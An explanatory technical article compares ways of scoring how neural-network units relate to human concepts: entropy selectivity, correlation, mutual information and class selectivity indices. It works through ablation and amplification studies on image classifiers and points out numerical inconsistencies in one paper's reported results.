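# Measuring how neurons and latent dimensions relate to human concepts: entropy-based selectivity, Pearson correlation, and the problem of correlated concepts

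## Units, concepts and the two basic scores

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of intermediate numbers, and interpretability researchers try to find out what those numbers represent. One of the simplest approaches is to study them one at a time. A researcher picks a single neuron, checks which inputs raise its value, and matches it to a concept, such as dogs or smiling. The match is usually based on a score that measures how closely the neuron's value follows a label in the data. For neurons in classifiers, researchers often use entropy to measure how far the responses concentrate on a few classes. For the internal variables of generative models, they often use the Pearson correlation with an attribute. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) uses both, the entropy score for a classifier of small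 photographs and the correlation for a model that generates faces.

### One number per input

To measure how part of a network relates to a concept, researchers run labelled inputs through the network, record one number per input for that part, and summarise how the number varies with the label. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) sets this out as two tables. One has a row for every input and a column for every neuron, and holds the activations (the values the neurons take). The other has the same rows and a column for every concept, and holds ones and zeros. Any measure of association between a column from one table and a column from the other gives a score. The calculation does not use the network's architecture, so the same statistics work on image models, language models and models of hospital records. But the tables also hold no information about what later layers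 do with the neuron's value, which causes much of the trouble with these scores.

A unit here means one scalar output inside a network, often a neuron. Many image networks, though, consist largely of convolutional filters, small pattern matchers that slide across the picture and produce a grid of values, one for each position. Chouman and colleagues average the grid to get one number per image. Averaging discards location and extent, so a strong response in one corner and a weak response everywhere can give the same number.

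A classifier is a network that learns to sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. Only its final outputs are assigned classes by design. Training doesn't label the units in between, so "this filter detects dogs" is a claim about the trained network that can be wrong.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns without labels. Its encoder takes an input, say a photograph of a face, and computes a short list of numbers, the latent code; its decoder takes the code and tries to rebuild the photograph. Each coordinate of the code is a latent dimension. The encoder does not produce a single point, though. For each latent dimension it computes a mean and a variance, and the decoder works from a random draw out of that bell curve. Training minimises

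$$\text{reconstruction error} + \beta \cdot D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

where the second term measures how far the encoder's distribution for the input lies from a standard normal distribution, whose coordinates are all independent of one another. In the plain VAE the weight β (beta) is 1. A beta-VAE usually sets it higher, which presses the latent dimensions harder towards independence and costs some sharpness in the rebuilt image. The hope is that each dimension then settles on one thing that varies in the data, such as the lighting or the angle of the head.

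A dimension that encodes one thing may not encode something a person would name. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, a review of methods for finding concepts inside networks, points out that such models are meant to capture the most prevalent independent factors of variation, which need not match human semantics. The beta weight favours independent dimensions, but human concepts are often not independent, so their labels overlap. This will become a practical problem with facial attributes that occur together.

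A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also encodes and reconstructs its input, but that input is the activations of another network. Its code is typically much wider than the activations, and a penalty or a hard limit keeps most of the code at zero for any given input. Each dimension of the code is an SAE feature. As Knauer and Rodner explain, a network with more independent concepts than neurons cannot give each concept its own orthogonal direction, so one concept often spreads over several neurons and one neuron often contributes to several concepts. An SAE is meant to separate these concepts, though it requires training a second model. Researchers can then score its features against labels exactly as they score neurons.

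Schwalbe defines a semantic concept as a notion that someone can describe in natural language and assign to an input or a patch of it. A concept may be a whole scene (rainy), an object (person), a part (leg), or a material, texture or colour. Its label may be a yes or no, one of several classes, a mask over pixels or a number on a scale. The researcher chooses the concepts and the type of label before computing any score, so a unit that detects stripes will not be identified as a stripe detector if nobody labelled stripes.

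Naming neurons after the stimuli that activate them began in neuroscience, long before these networks, with single-cell recording. An experimenter places an electrode by one neuron, presents a series of stimuli and counts the spikes. The idea of a "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds to only one concept, also comes from neuroscience. Rolls and Tovee (1995) describe neurons in the temporal cortex that respond more than twice as strongly to the most effective face as to the most effective non-face stimulus. Lehky, Sejnowski and Desimone (2005), in *Selectivity and sparseness in the responses of striate complex cells*, showed macaques a large set of images and scored the selectivity of visual neurons by the kurtosis of their responses (how much of the variation comes from rare, extreme values) or by their entropy. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011), in *Statistics of visual responses in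 primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli*, recorded the responses of 674 neurons to 806 photographs, giving a table much like the activation table above. Median kurtosis was 1.88 for single neurons across images and 9.61 for single images across neurons, so whether a neuron responds to few images is a separate question from whether an image activates few neurons. Their entropy measure also differs from the one used for classifiers, because it describes how often a cell fires weakly or strongly, regardless of what the pictures show.

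### Entropy

Shannon entropy measures how evenly a set of shares is spread. For shares $p_1, \dots, p_n$ that add up to one,

$$H(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The maximum entropy for $n$ outcomes is $\log_2 n$, so dividing by that gives a normalised entropy between 0 and 1. To apply this to a unit, we divide its mean activation for each class by the sum of those means. The results have the form of a probability distribution, although they are not actual probabilities. Entropy-based selectivity is one minus the normalised entropy, so it is 0 for a unit equally active for all classes and 1 for a unit active for a single class.

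Suppose a unit's mean activation is 7 for dogs and 1 each for cats, cars and ships. The shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the entropy is 1.36 bits out of a possible 2. The selectivity is only 0.32, even though the unit is seven times as active for dogs as for any of the others. A selectivity of 0.2 or 0.3 reported in a paper may therefore still reflect a strong preference for one concept.

Taste researchers have used nearly the same formula for decades. According to *Neural Coding in the rNST* (2007), earlier work counted how many of the basic tastes produced a response in a neuron, so the result depended heavily on the experimenter's threshold for a response. Smith and Travers introduced the entropy measure in 1979 to remove that threshold. In one nerve from the tongue, fibres that respond best to sugar have a mean normalised entropy of 0.39, against 0.67 for those that respond best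 to acid. At the first relay in the brainstem, neurons that respond best to sugar have a mean of 0.59, probably because each receives input from several kinds of fibre. Subtracting any of these values from 1 gives the classifier score.

The score measures how concentrated a unit's activity is across classes, but not which classes it favors, so shuffling the class names leaves the score unchanged and the favored classes have to be looked up separately. The score is also sensitive to a constant baseline. Adding 3 to every mean in the example gives 10, 4, 4 and 4, and lowers the selectivity from 0.32 to 0.07, although the mean for dogs is still 6 points above the others. Values between 0 and 1 also depend on the formula. Lifetime sparseness, which *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons recorded with two-photon imaging* applies to visual neurons and *Target-dependent routing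 of sensory information in the olfactory system* applies to smell, has the same endpoints with the same meaning, but it gives 0.69 for the original dog unit. Both values are correct, but "moderately selective" means little unless the reader knows which formula was used.

### Pearson correlation

Shares only make sense when no mean is negative. Classifier units often meet that condition, because a common activation function (the ReLU) cuts off everything below zero. The latent dimensions of a VAE do not: training centres them near zero, and they take both signs. Attributes such as smiling and wearing glasses are also not exclusive classes, since one face can have both. Correlation copes with both difficulties. For a unit's values $x$ and a concept label $y$,

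$$r = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(x, y)}{\sigma_x \, \sigma_y}$$

where the covariance is the average product of the two variables' deviations from their means and the $\sigma$ are standard deviations. The result runs from -1 to 1, and the sign shows which way the dimension points.

Three of six faces smile. A latent dimension has the values 1, 0.5 and 0 for the smiling faces and 0, -0.5 and -1 for the others. The Pearson correlation between the dimension and smiling is 0.77.

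With a yes-or-no label the formula reduces to something more telling:

$$r = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_0}{\sigma_x}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

Here $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_0$ are the mean values with and without the concept, and $p$ is the share of inputs that have it. The correlation therefore depends on both how common the concept is and how far the unit's value shifts. If the two means lie one standard deviation apart, the correlation is 0.5 for an attribute that half the faces have and 0.14 for one that 2 percent have. Ranking attributes by correlation thus favours common ones, and a dimension may be named after a common attribute even when a rare one shifts it just as much.

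### Mutual information

Pearson correlation measures only linear relations, so it can miss a concept that a dimension fully determines. For example, a latent dimension could encode head angle as -1 for a face turned left, 0 for a frontal face and 1 for a face turned right. In a set of four faces, with one turned each way and two frontal, the correlation between this dimension and the concept "in profile" is exactly zero because the two profiles cancel. The dimension's value still determines whether each face is in profile.

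Mutual information catches this. It is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable that comes from knowing the other:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

In the example, the label has an entropy of 1 bit before the dimension's value is known and 0 bits after, so the mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no label. Mutual information is zero for independent variables. Knauer and Rodner use it as their basic measure of association between a neuron and a concept.

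Mutual information has no sign, so it does not show whether to turn a dimension up or down to get more of the concept. Activations are continuous, so researchers have to sort them into bins or use another estimator. With few inputs, the usual estimate tends to be above zero even for unrelated variables. A rare label also has low entropy, which limits how much mutual information it can have with any dimension.

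### Three claims behind one score

Chouman and colleagues imagine a practitioner who asks about an image classifier, "which filters encode 'dog', and what happens if I amplify them?" This question combines at least three claims that need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that a unit is associated with a concept, meaning that its activity varies with the concept. Correlation and mutual information measure this association directly in a given dataset. A high value over a reasonable number of inputs is enough to establish it, though the value may differ on other inputs.

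A further claim, exclusivity, is that the activity goes with this concept and no other. A correlation with smiling does not establish this on its own, because the same dimension may correlate just as well with five other attributes. Entropy seems better suited because it compares all the classes at once, but it covers only the classes on the list. A filter that is active for dogs and for no other class in the data might be a filter for fur, or for lawns if dogs are the only class photographed on grass. A similar doubt applies to the neurons that Rolls and Tovee describe, although the comparison set there was broad and included gratings, simple shapes and complex three-dimensional objects.

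The strongest claim is that the network relies on the unit when it handles the concept. No statistic computed from activations and labels can establish this. Suppose two units have identical values on every input, but the next layer takes input from only one of them. Every score in this section is the same for both, even though only one affects later computation. To tell them apart, a researcher has to intervene. Chouman and colleagues test whether amplifying the chosen filters produces the behaviour (sufficiency) and whether setting them to zero disrupts it (necessity).

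The brain can also use a neuron for a concept without that neuron responding to the concept exclusively. *Satb2 neurons in the parabrachial nucleus mediate taste perception* reports a mean normalised entropy of 0.81 across 54 neurons in a brainstem taste area in mice. About a fifth responded to every stimulus and only a few to a single taste, so most would rank near the bottom on a selectivity score. In a separate experiment, the researchers inactivated the Satb2 neurons, and the animals' innate taste preferences and aversions weakened.

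## Filters of an image classifier scored by entropy

Chouman and colleagues computed the entropy score of every filter in a small classifier they trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs. Each photograph belongs to one of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The network has 224 filters in three convolutional layers (32, 64 and 128) and classifies 84.66 percent of the test photographs correctly.

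### From feature maps to one score

For each filter $f$, the calculation averages the grid of values after the ReLU over positions, then averages the results by class over 10,000 photographs. The ten class means, turned into shares $p_f(c)$, give the score:

$$s_f = 1 - \frac{H(p_f)}{\log 10}$$

The base of the logarithm cancels out. Averaging over positions is one way to summarize the grid. The network instead applies max pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small block. A filter that responds strongly to one small spot can therefore pass a large value to the next layer and still have a low average.

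A filter that is equally active for $k$ of the ten classes and inactive for the rest scores $1 - \log k / \log 10$, which is 0.70 for two classes, 0.52 for three and 0.30 for five. Conversely, a filter would score $s$ if it responded equally to $10^{1-s}$ classes and not to the others, so a score of 0.16 corresponds to equal activity for about seven classes.

### A score for the filter, not for a class

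The paper writes the score as $s_{f,c}$, with an index for the class, and describes keeping the three classes with the highest selectivity for each filter. But the right-hand side of the formula does not depend on the class, because the entropy sums over all ten. Taken literally, the formula gives a filter the same score for every class, so it cannot rank the classes.

In the paper's experiments, Chouman and colleagues amplify filters or set them to zero. To choose filters for a target class, they keep only those whose selectivity is highest for that class. But the printed formula gives each filter the same selectivity for all ten classes, so the ranking has to come from the class means or the shares, which put the classes in the same order.

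The values they stored evidently differ between classes. In one analysis they describe each class by its values across the 128 filters of the third layer and compare the classes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two proportional lists of numbers. The similarity is 0.97 for cats and dogs but only 0.59 for airplanes and frogs. If the lists held the entropy scores, every class would have the same list and every pair would have a similarity of 1. According to the caption, the lists come from the stored class means, which would explain why the similarities vary.

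Other values in the paper are harder to interpret. It gives filter 81 in the third layer a selectivity of 0.92 for dogs and 0.31 for cats, but the entropy formula produces only one value per filter. The two numbers cannot be shares either, because they add up to more than one. They could be class means before normalisation, though the paper does not label them that way. It also counts 24 selective filters for deer and between 29 and 57 for each of the other classes. Those counts add up to at least 313 in a network with 224 filters, so some filters must count for more than one class.

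### Two indices that rank filters differently

Entropy is only one way to turn class means into a selectivity score. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, used a class selectivity index adapted from neuroscience:

$$\text{class selectivity index} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the highest class mean and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the average of the other class means. The index has the same endpoints as the entropy score, but the two can differ widely in between.

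Entropy and the class selectivity index can rank filters differently, as two invented filters show. Filter A has a class mean of 1.0 for dogs and 0.1 for each of the other nine classes. Filter B has a class mean of 1.0 for both dogs and cats and 0 for the other eight. B is far more selective by entropy score (0.70 versus 0.25 for A), but A is slightly more selective by the index (0.82 versus 0.80 for B).

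Filter A gets a low entropy-based selectivity score because its weak responses add up. Each is a tenth of the response to dogs, but together they make up 47 percent of the total, so the filter scores the same as one equally active for between five and six classes. The index gives filter A a higher score because it compares the top class with the average of the others. This also raises filter B's score, because its strong response to cats is averaged with eight zeros to give 0.11.

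The index ignores how activity is distributed among the classes below the top one. Suppose another filter has a mean of 1.0 for dogs and 0.11 for each of the other nine classes. Its index is 0.80, the same as filter B's, but its entropy score is only 0.22. Filter B responds only to two animals, while this filter responds to every class but much more strongly to dogs. Someone looking for a "dog filter" might well choose this one despite its much lower entropy score, because filter B has no single top class.

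The entropy score also depends heavily on the number of classes. If filter A came from a classifier with 1,000 classes and had a mean of 0.1 for each of the other 999, its index would still be 0.82, but its entropy score would fall from 0.25 to 0.002 because the weak responses would make up 99 percent of the total. An entropy score from a ten-class dataset is therefore not comparable with one from a dataset with many more classes, even when both are divided by their maximum entropy.

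Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, do without class means. They collect the $N$ image crops that activate a neuron most and weight each by its activation relative to the neuron's maximum. From the weights they compute each class's share of the total. They then find $M$, the smallest number of classes whose shares reach a chosen threshold, and define the index as

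$$\gamma = \frac{N - M}{N - 1}$$

The index is 1 if one class is enough to reach the threshold, and 0 if every crop comes from a different class and all are needed. In the experiments, $N$ was 100 and the threshold was the full total. At that setting, every class that appears among the 100 crops counts regardless of its weight, so 99 dog crops and one cat crop give the same index as 50 of each.

Rafegas and colleagues applied the index to a network trained on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. In the last of the network's five convolutional layers, more than half the neurons scored above 0.6. The 100 crops for such a neuron can still include up to 40 different classes, which they reasonably call selective with 1,000 possible classes. The same settings would be useless on CIFAR-10, because at most ten classes can appear and no filter could score below 0.91.

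The table compares the three scores. Its last row repeats filter B with 0.5 added to every class mean. The top-image column assumes that every image's activation equals its class mean, because the class means alone do not determine that index.

| Filter | Class means | Entropy score | Class selectivity index | Top-image index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | one of 1.0, nine of 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
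| B | two of 1.0, eight of 0 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| B plus 0.5 | two of 1.5, eight of 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.99 |

None of the three accounts for how similar the classes are. A filter for cats and dogs gets the same scores as one for frogs and ships, although the first could be a filter for furry faces and the second has no obvious description. Rafegas and colleagues partly address this by showing a neuron's classes alongside the broader categories above them in WordNet, a hierarchy of English word meanings. This can reveal a concept that several classes share, but it doesn't change the index.

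### The zero point and negative values

Adding a constant baseline lowers filter B's entropy score from 0.70 to 0.06, as the last row of the table shows. The class selectivity index falls less, and the top-image index does not change because adding a constant does not affect which images rank highest. Multiplying all the means by a constant changes none of the three measures.

Shifts like this can arise in real networks. In the classifier of Chouman and colleagues, batch normalisation before each ReLU standardises a filter's output and then applies a learned scale and offset. A larger offset lifts more values above the ReLU's cut-off and raises the activity for every class. Later layers can compensate for a constant baseline with their own offsets, so two filters could be almost equally useful to the rest of the network but have very different entropy scores. A low score may mean that a filter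 barely distinguishes the classes, or that it distinguishes them on top of a high baseline, and the class means show which is the case.

Negative class means cause a worse problem. They can occur when the values are taken before the ReLU, or when the activation function can output negative values. Suppose the means for three classes are 1.0, 0.5 and -1.4. Dividing each by their sum, 0.1, gives "shares" of 10, 5 and -14, and the entropy is undefined because a negative number has no real logarithm. The class selectivity index can still be computed, but it is 2.6, when its maximum should be 1.

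There are several ways to handle negative means, and they give different entropy scores. Setting negative means to zero gives 0.42 in this example, but discards any difference between two classes whose means are both negative. Subtracting the lowest mean from all three gives 0.38, but assigns a zero response to at least one class in every filter. Taking absolute values gives 0.07 and makes the most suppressed class look like the one the filter responds to most. Any of these could be defensible for a particular purpose, but a paper has to state which one it uses. The top-image index with a full threshold uses only the order of the images, so it avoids the choice.

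### What class means leave out

A class mean also hides differences between images of the same class. One filter might output 0.1 for every dog photograph, while another outputs 1.0 for a tenth of them, perhaps those with a visible tongue, and 0 for the rest. If both output 0 for every other class, their class means are identical, so both have an entropy score of 1 and a class selectivity index of 1. With 1,000 photographs per class, the top 100 images for each filter are all dogs, so the top-image index is also 1 for both.

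Mutual information does distinguish the two filters. In a set with ten equally common classes, the label "dog" has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The first filter removes all of that uncertainty. The second removes only 0.03 bits because it misses nine dogs out of ten, so calling it a "dog detector" would overstate what it does.

Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that their class selectivity index is an imperfect measure of information, since a unit with a little information about every class would have a low index. They repeated their analyses with mutual information. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with batch normalisation had filters with lower class selectivity but higher mutual information with the classes than networks trained without it.

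A filter may also be selective for something other than the listed classes. Rafegas and colleagues scored the same ImageNet neurons for colour by measuring how far the main colour variation in an average of a neuron's top images departs from the grey axis. About 40 percent of neurons in the first layer and 30 percent in the second were colour selective, though they found almost no class selectivity in those layers. The network also used colour to classify images, since its error rate rose from 27.5 to 51.1 percent on greyscale versions of the test images. Class selectivity increased with depth, as Morcos and colleagues also found in their own networks. Low class scores are therefore expected in early layers and are weak evidence about whether a filter has a clear function.

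The score also depends on which images go into the averages. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained networks to reproduce the internal representations of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The neurons were less selective, meaning their activation differed less between classes, on images from a different distribution than on images like those used in training. They argue that neurons learn background features along with object features, even when the background is uncorrelated with the class, so an unfamiliar background can weaken the response to a familiar object.

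### A stored score that does not match its class means

Chouman and colleagues report detailed statistics for one filter, filter 0 in the first layer. Its mean activation is 0.128 over all images, and its highest class means are 0.154 for automobiles, 0.142 for frogs and 0.138 for trucks. Its stored selectivity is 0.16.

The differences between these class means are smaller than the variation within a class. The mean for automobiles is only 0.026 above the overall mean, while their standard deviation is 0.045, so many automobile photographs must activate the filter less than an average photograph does. With 1,000 photographs per class, the higher mean for automobiles is unlikely to be due to chance, but it would be a poor basis for recognising an automobile.

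A score of 0.16 is too high for such a filter, even though the paper prints only three of the ten class means. The test set has the same number of photographs of each class, so the ten means must add up to 1.28. The three printed means add up to 0.434, which leaves 0.846 for the other seven. None of those can exceed 0.138, because the printed means are the three highest. The entropy score is greatest when the seven are as uneven as possible, with six at 0.138 and one at 0.018, but even then it is only 0.027. If the seven are equal, it is 0.002.

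Rounding in the printed values cannot explain a difference that large. The class selectivity index doesn't explain it either, since it would be about 0.10 for this filter. The appendices describe only the entropy formula and give no reason for the difference. The stored value may come from another formula, different data or an error in the code, and the published numbers do not show which.

The mismatch matters because the paper's system uses a language model to answer questions about filters from stored statistics. The test of factual accuracy checks whether the numbers in an answer match the stored ones. An answer that gives filter 0 a selectivity of 0.16 therefore passes, although the printed class means imply a score at least five times lower.

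## What happens when selective units are removed or amplified

A selectivity score does not show whether the network relies on the unit. Researchers test this by ablation, which means fixing the unit's value, usually at zero, and measuring how much worse the network performs. In 2018, one such test started a dispute because its result was awkward for researchers who study selective units.

### One unit at a time

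Morcos and colleagues removed units one by one from three trained networks: a fully connected network for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They ranked the units by class selectivity index and by how much prediction error (the loss) on test images rose after each removal. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.095 for the digit network and -0.428 for the CIFAR-10 network, where the more selective filters tended to matter less. In the ImageNet network, selective filters were no more important than the rest. Measuring selectivity with mutual information instead gave similar results.

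Some units mattered more than others, but selectivity was a poor predictor of which ones. Engineers who shrink networks by deleting filters often choose them by the total size of their weights, which predicts fairly well how much damage each deletion will do. This total was unrelated to selectivity in the ImageNet network and negatively correlated with it in the CIFAR-10 network. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that methods based on studying them might be misleading.

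Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed the result for overall accuracy but objected to that measure. One of their networks was AlexNet, an early convolutional network, which they trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Removing a filter in its fifth convolutional layer that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but lowered accuracy by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. Overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies, because every class has the same number of test images. Averaged over 365 classes, the combined loss of 38 points for these two is 0.1 points, about half of the net fall.

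The bed filter was not unusual. Removing any one of more than half the filters in that layer lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest drop was 50 points, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. Some of this could be chance, because the largest drop among 365 classes will be sizeable even if the changes are random. To check, Zhou and colleagues removed random directions, each a mixture of many filters. The worst-hit class then lost less accuracy than it did when they removed real filters, even though chance could inflate both results equally.

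The more selective a filter was, the less its removal hurt overall accuracy and the more it hurt the worst-hit class. Selectivity was less reliable for predicting which class that would be. Zhou and colleagues used three copies of the network to train a simple classifier that predicted the worst-hit class from a filter's selectivity for each class. When they tested it on two other copies, it was right for 38 percent of filters, which is far better than chance with 365 classes.

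Zhou and colleagues also removed filters in groups, each time adding the filter whose removal would most reduce accuracy on a chosen class. Removing five filters lowered that accuracy by about 28 points and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random groups had almost no effect. A class can therefore depend on a handful of filters, but the experiment doesn't show that a selectivity score would find them, because they chose the filters by how much removing them reduced accuracy.

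### Three kinds of information, and removal in groups

Removing a single unit can also understate its role, because another unit may carry the same information. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units mattered for most classes, some for specific classes and some not at all, and attributed the network's robustness partly to redundant units. Because of this redundancy, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, ranked neurons and removed them cumulatively from the bottom or the top of the ranking. They then compared the damage with that caused by cumulative removal in random order.

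They ranked the neurons by three quantities, treating each neuron's output $T$ as simply on or off. Two of them are the entropy of the neuron's own activation, which measures how much its output varies from image to image whatever the class, and its mutual information with the class $Y$. The other is Kullback-Leibler (KL) selectivity:

$$\text{KL selectivity} = \max_y \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{T \mid Y=y}\,\|\,P_T\big)$$

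KL selectivity is the largest difference, across classes, between a neuron's behaviour on one class and its behaviour on all images. The average of these differences over the classes is the mutual information, so mutual information can never exceed KL selectivity.

Three hypothetical neurons show how far the quantities can diverge. The dataset has ten equally common classes, and each neuron's output is constant whenever it is active.

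| The neuron is active for | Entropy of its activation (bits) | Mutual information with the class (bits) | KL selectivity (bits) | Entropy-based selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a random half of every class | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| all dogs and nothing else | 0.47 | 0.47 | 3.32 | 1.00 |
| every image in five classes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The first neuron varies as much as an on-off output can, but is useless for classification. Mutual information is higher for the five-class neuron, while KL selectivity is higher for the dog neuron. The gap between the two measures widens with more classes. With 1,000 classes, a perfect dog neuron would have a mutual information of only 0.01 bits and a KL selectivity of nearly 10.

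Amjad and colleagues tested fully connected networks trained on digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, and averaged each result over at least 35 trained copies. When they ranked all the neurons of a digit network together, deleting those with the lowest entropy or mutual information did more damage than deleting neurons at random. Deleting neurons with low KL selectivity did slightly less damage than random deletion, but this did not hold across datasets and activation functions.

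Layer depth explains this result. All three quantities tend to rise from one layer to the next, so the lowest-ranked neurons were mostly in the first layer, whose output feeds all the later layers. Amjad and colleagues then ranked the neurons within each layer separately. In networks with ReLU activations, deleting neurons with high mutual information or KL selectivity generally did more damage than random deletion, and deleting the low-ranked ones did less. Entropy was a weaker guide, as the first row of the table would suggest. This kind of reversal, which appears when separate groups are pooled, is known as Simpson's paradox.

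There were exceptions even within layers. In the second layer of the clothing network, deleting neurons with low KL selectivity did more damage than deleting neurons at random. The relation was also weak in networks with batch normalisation and in networks with sigmoid activations, which squeeze every output between 0 and 1.

Redundancy also limits how well a neuron's selectivity predicts its importance. In the last hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, 100 of the highest-ranked neurons were enough for full accuracy, yet Amjad and colleagues had to delete about 250 to destroy classification. Most of those neurons carried information about the class without being needed for classification. Two neurons can also be informative together when neither is informative alone. For example, an image might belong to one of two classes exactly when one neuron is active and the other is not. If each neuron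 is active half the time, independently of the other, the pair determines the class but each neuron has zero mutual information with it, so any score computed for one unit at a time would miss both.

### Training a network to be less selective

Removing a unit from a finished network tests a network whose training assumed that the unit would be there. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, asked whether networks need to learn selective units in the first place. They added a term to the training objective:

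$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha \cdot \text{mean class selectivity index}$$

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. Selectivity is averaged over the filters in each convolutional layer, then over the layers. They trained 20 networks at each value of α and did not regularise the output layer, since it has to be selective by definition.

For ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, on a reduced version of ImageNet, a moderate penalty on selectivity lowered the mean selectivity index from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57 to 53.60 percent. A stronger penalty lowered the index to 0.12, with accuracy about the same as without any penalty. Accuracy began to fall when the index dropped below 0.10. A smaller network on CIFAR-10 did not become more accurate, but its mean selectivity could be reduced by a factor of about 2.5 with no loss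 of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of roughly 2 percent.

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, and ResNet18 fell to about 25 percent at the strongest setting. Penalties of the same size did much less harm, which suggests that the damage didn't come only from adding a large extra term to training. At a strength of 2, accuracy was 6 percent higher with the penalty than with the reward.

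A network could remain selective despite the penalty if its selectivity moved from single filters to combinations of them. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective linear combination of filters in each layer. Its selectivity generally fell as the penalty grew, but it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. Those layers still had selective directions even though their individual filters had become less selective.

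These results concern selectivity for classes in image classifiers and may not extend to simpler features. Leavitt and Morcos cite work by Ukita (2018) in which removing filters selective for edge orientation did more damage than removing less selective ones. Networks can also be judged by measures other than accuracy on clean test images. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), a follow-up study found that lower selectivity makes networks more robust to natural corruptions of the input. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that the same study found higher selectivity protects against adversarial attacks, which are inputs deliberately altered to cause errors.

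The 2023 paper also concludes from its own experiments that class selectivity is important for learning in the first epochs (passes through the training data). This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 results, because a penalty applied from the start should then have slowed or damaged learning. Perhaps a moderate penalty leaves enough selectivity in the early epochs. Leavitt and Morcos did not study how the penalty's effect changes during training, apart from one control that phased the penalty in over five epochs.

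### Amplifying and zeroing eight filters

Chouman and colleagues (2026) intervened on a trained network, the small CIFAR-10 classifier whose filters they had scored by entropy. They ran two tests, each on eight filters at a time.

The amplification test used all 90 ordered pairs of different classes. Each trial took an image of one class and multiplied the outputs of eight filters associated with the other class, the target, by 30, 50 or 70. A trial succeeded if the prediction switched to the target and the target's probability rose by more than 0.1. When the filters were ones whose top class was the target, 76.3 percent of the 270 trials succeeded. The success rate was 58.9 percent when filters were ranked by stored selectivity alone and 6.7 percent when they were chosen at random.

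The 17.4-point gap between the first two comes from filters that respond to several classes. If a filter responds to cats but more strongly to dogs, amplifying it strengthens the wrong class. In early trials, trying to turn a dog into a cat sometimes raised the probability of "dog".

The amplification factors are far larger than the system's default of 1.5 for interactive use. For filter 0 in the first layer, 30 times the mean activation is about twelve times the recorded maximum, and values this large did not occur in training. The test therefore shows that the chosen filters push the prediction towards the target when they are forced far outside their normal range, but not that their ordinary activity does so. At a factor of 10, the success rate was only 44 percent.

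Amplifying random filters produced the target class only 6.7 percent of the time, which shows that large amplification alone rarely produces a particular class. It may still change the prediction often. Even if amplifying random filters always switched the prediction to another class, it would produce the target only about one time in nine, or 11 percent.

The reported success rates are also hard to reconcile. Chouman and colleagues report that 25 of the 90 pairs failed at every factor in an initial sweep from 10 to 100, so at most 65 pairs, or 72 percent, could have succeeded at any one factor. But they give rates of 73.3, 75.6 and 80.0 percent for factors of 30, 50 and 70. The runs may have differed in their source images or the number of filters. A later search, with factors as high as 1,000, repeated amplification and other images, brought the total to 88 successful pairs. Chouman and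 colleagues rightly keep 76.3 percent as the main result, since a search that long would probably find some way to switch most predictions.

The zeroing test stays closer to normal operation. Chouman and colleagues took images that the network classified correctly, set eight filters for the correct class to zero and measured accuracy again. Accuracy fell by 38.3 points, from 100 to 61.7 percent, compared with 3.6 points when they zeroed random filters. The gap in accuracy loss between chosen and random filters grew from 11.2 points with three filters to 25.3 with five and 34.7 with eight. The random filters matched the chosen ones in number but could still differ in layer or usual activity, and removing very active filters may do more damage whatever they respond to.

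For this test, the paper lists 100 correctly classified images per class in the text but 1,000 in the table. The figure of 1,000 cannot be right, because it would include every test image, even those the network misclassifies. Perhaps it is the total over the ten classes. Either way, the overall loss of 38.3 points is far too large to be sampling error. The results for single classes are less certain, because with 100 images per class, each image counts for a full point.

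Zeroing eight filters selective for deer reduced performance by only 4.7 points more than zeroing random ones, compared with an average gap of 38 points for the other nine classes. Yet deer was among the easiest classes to produce by amplification. Chouman and colleagues point to the small number of selective filters for deer and the more even spread of selectivity among them. But a smaller number should make the effect of zeroing eight larger, because eight is then a larger share of the total. Redundancy fits the results better. If other filters also carry enough information about deer, the network can do without these eight, even though forcing them to extreme values still produces the class.

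### Where the results conflict

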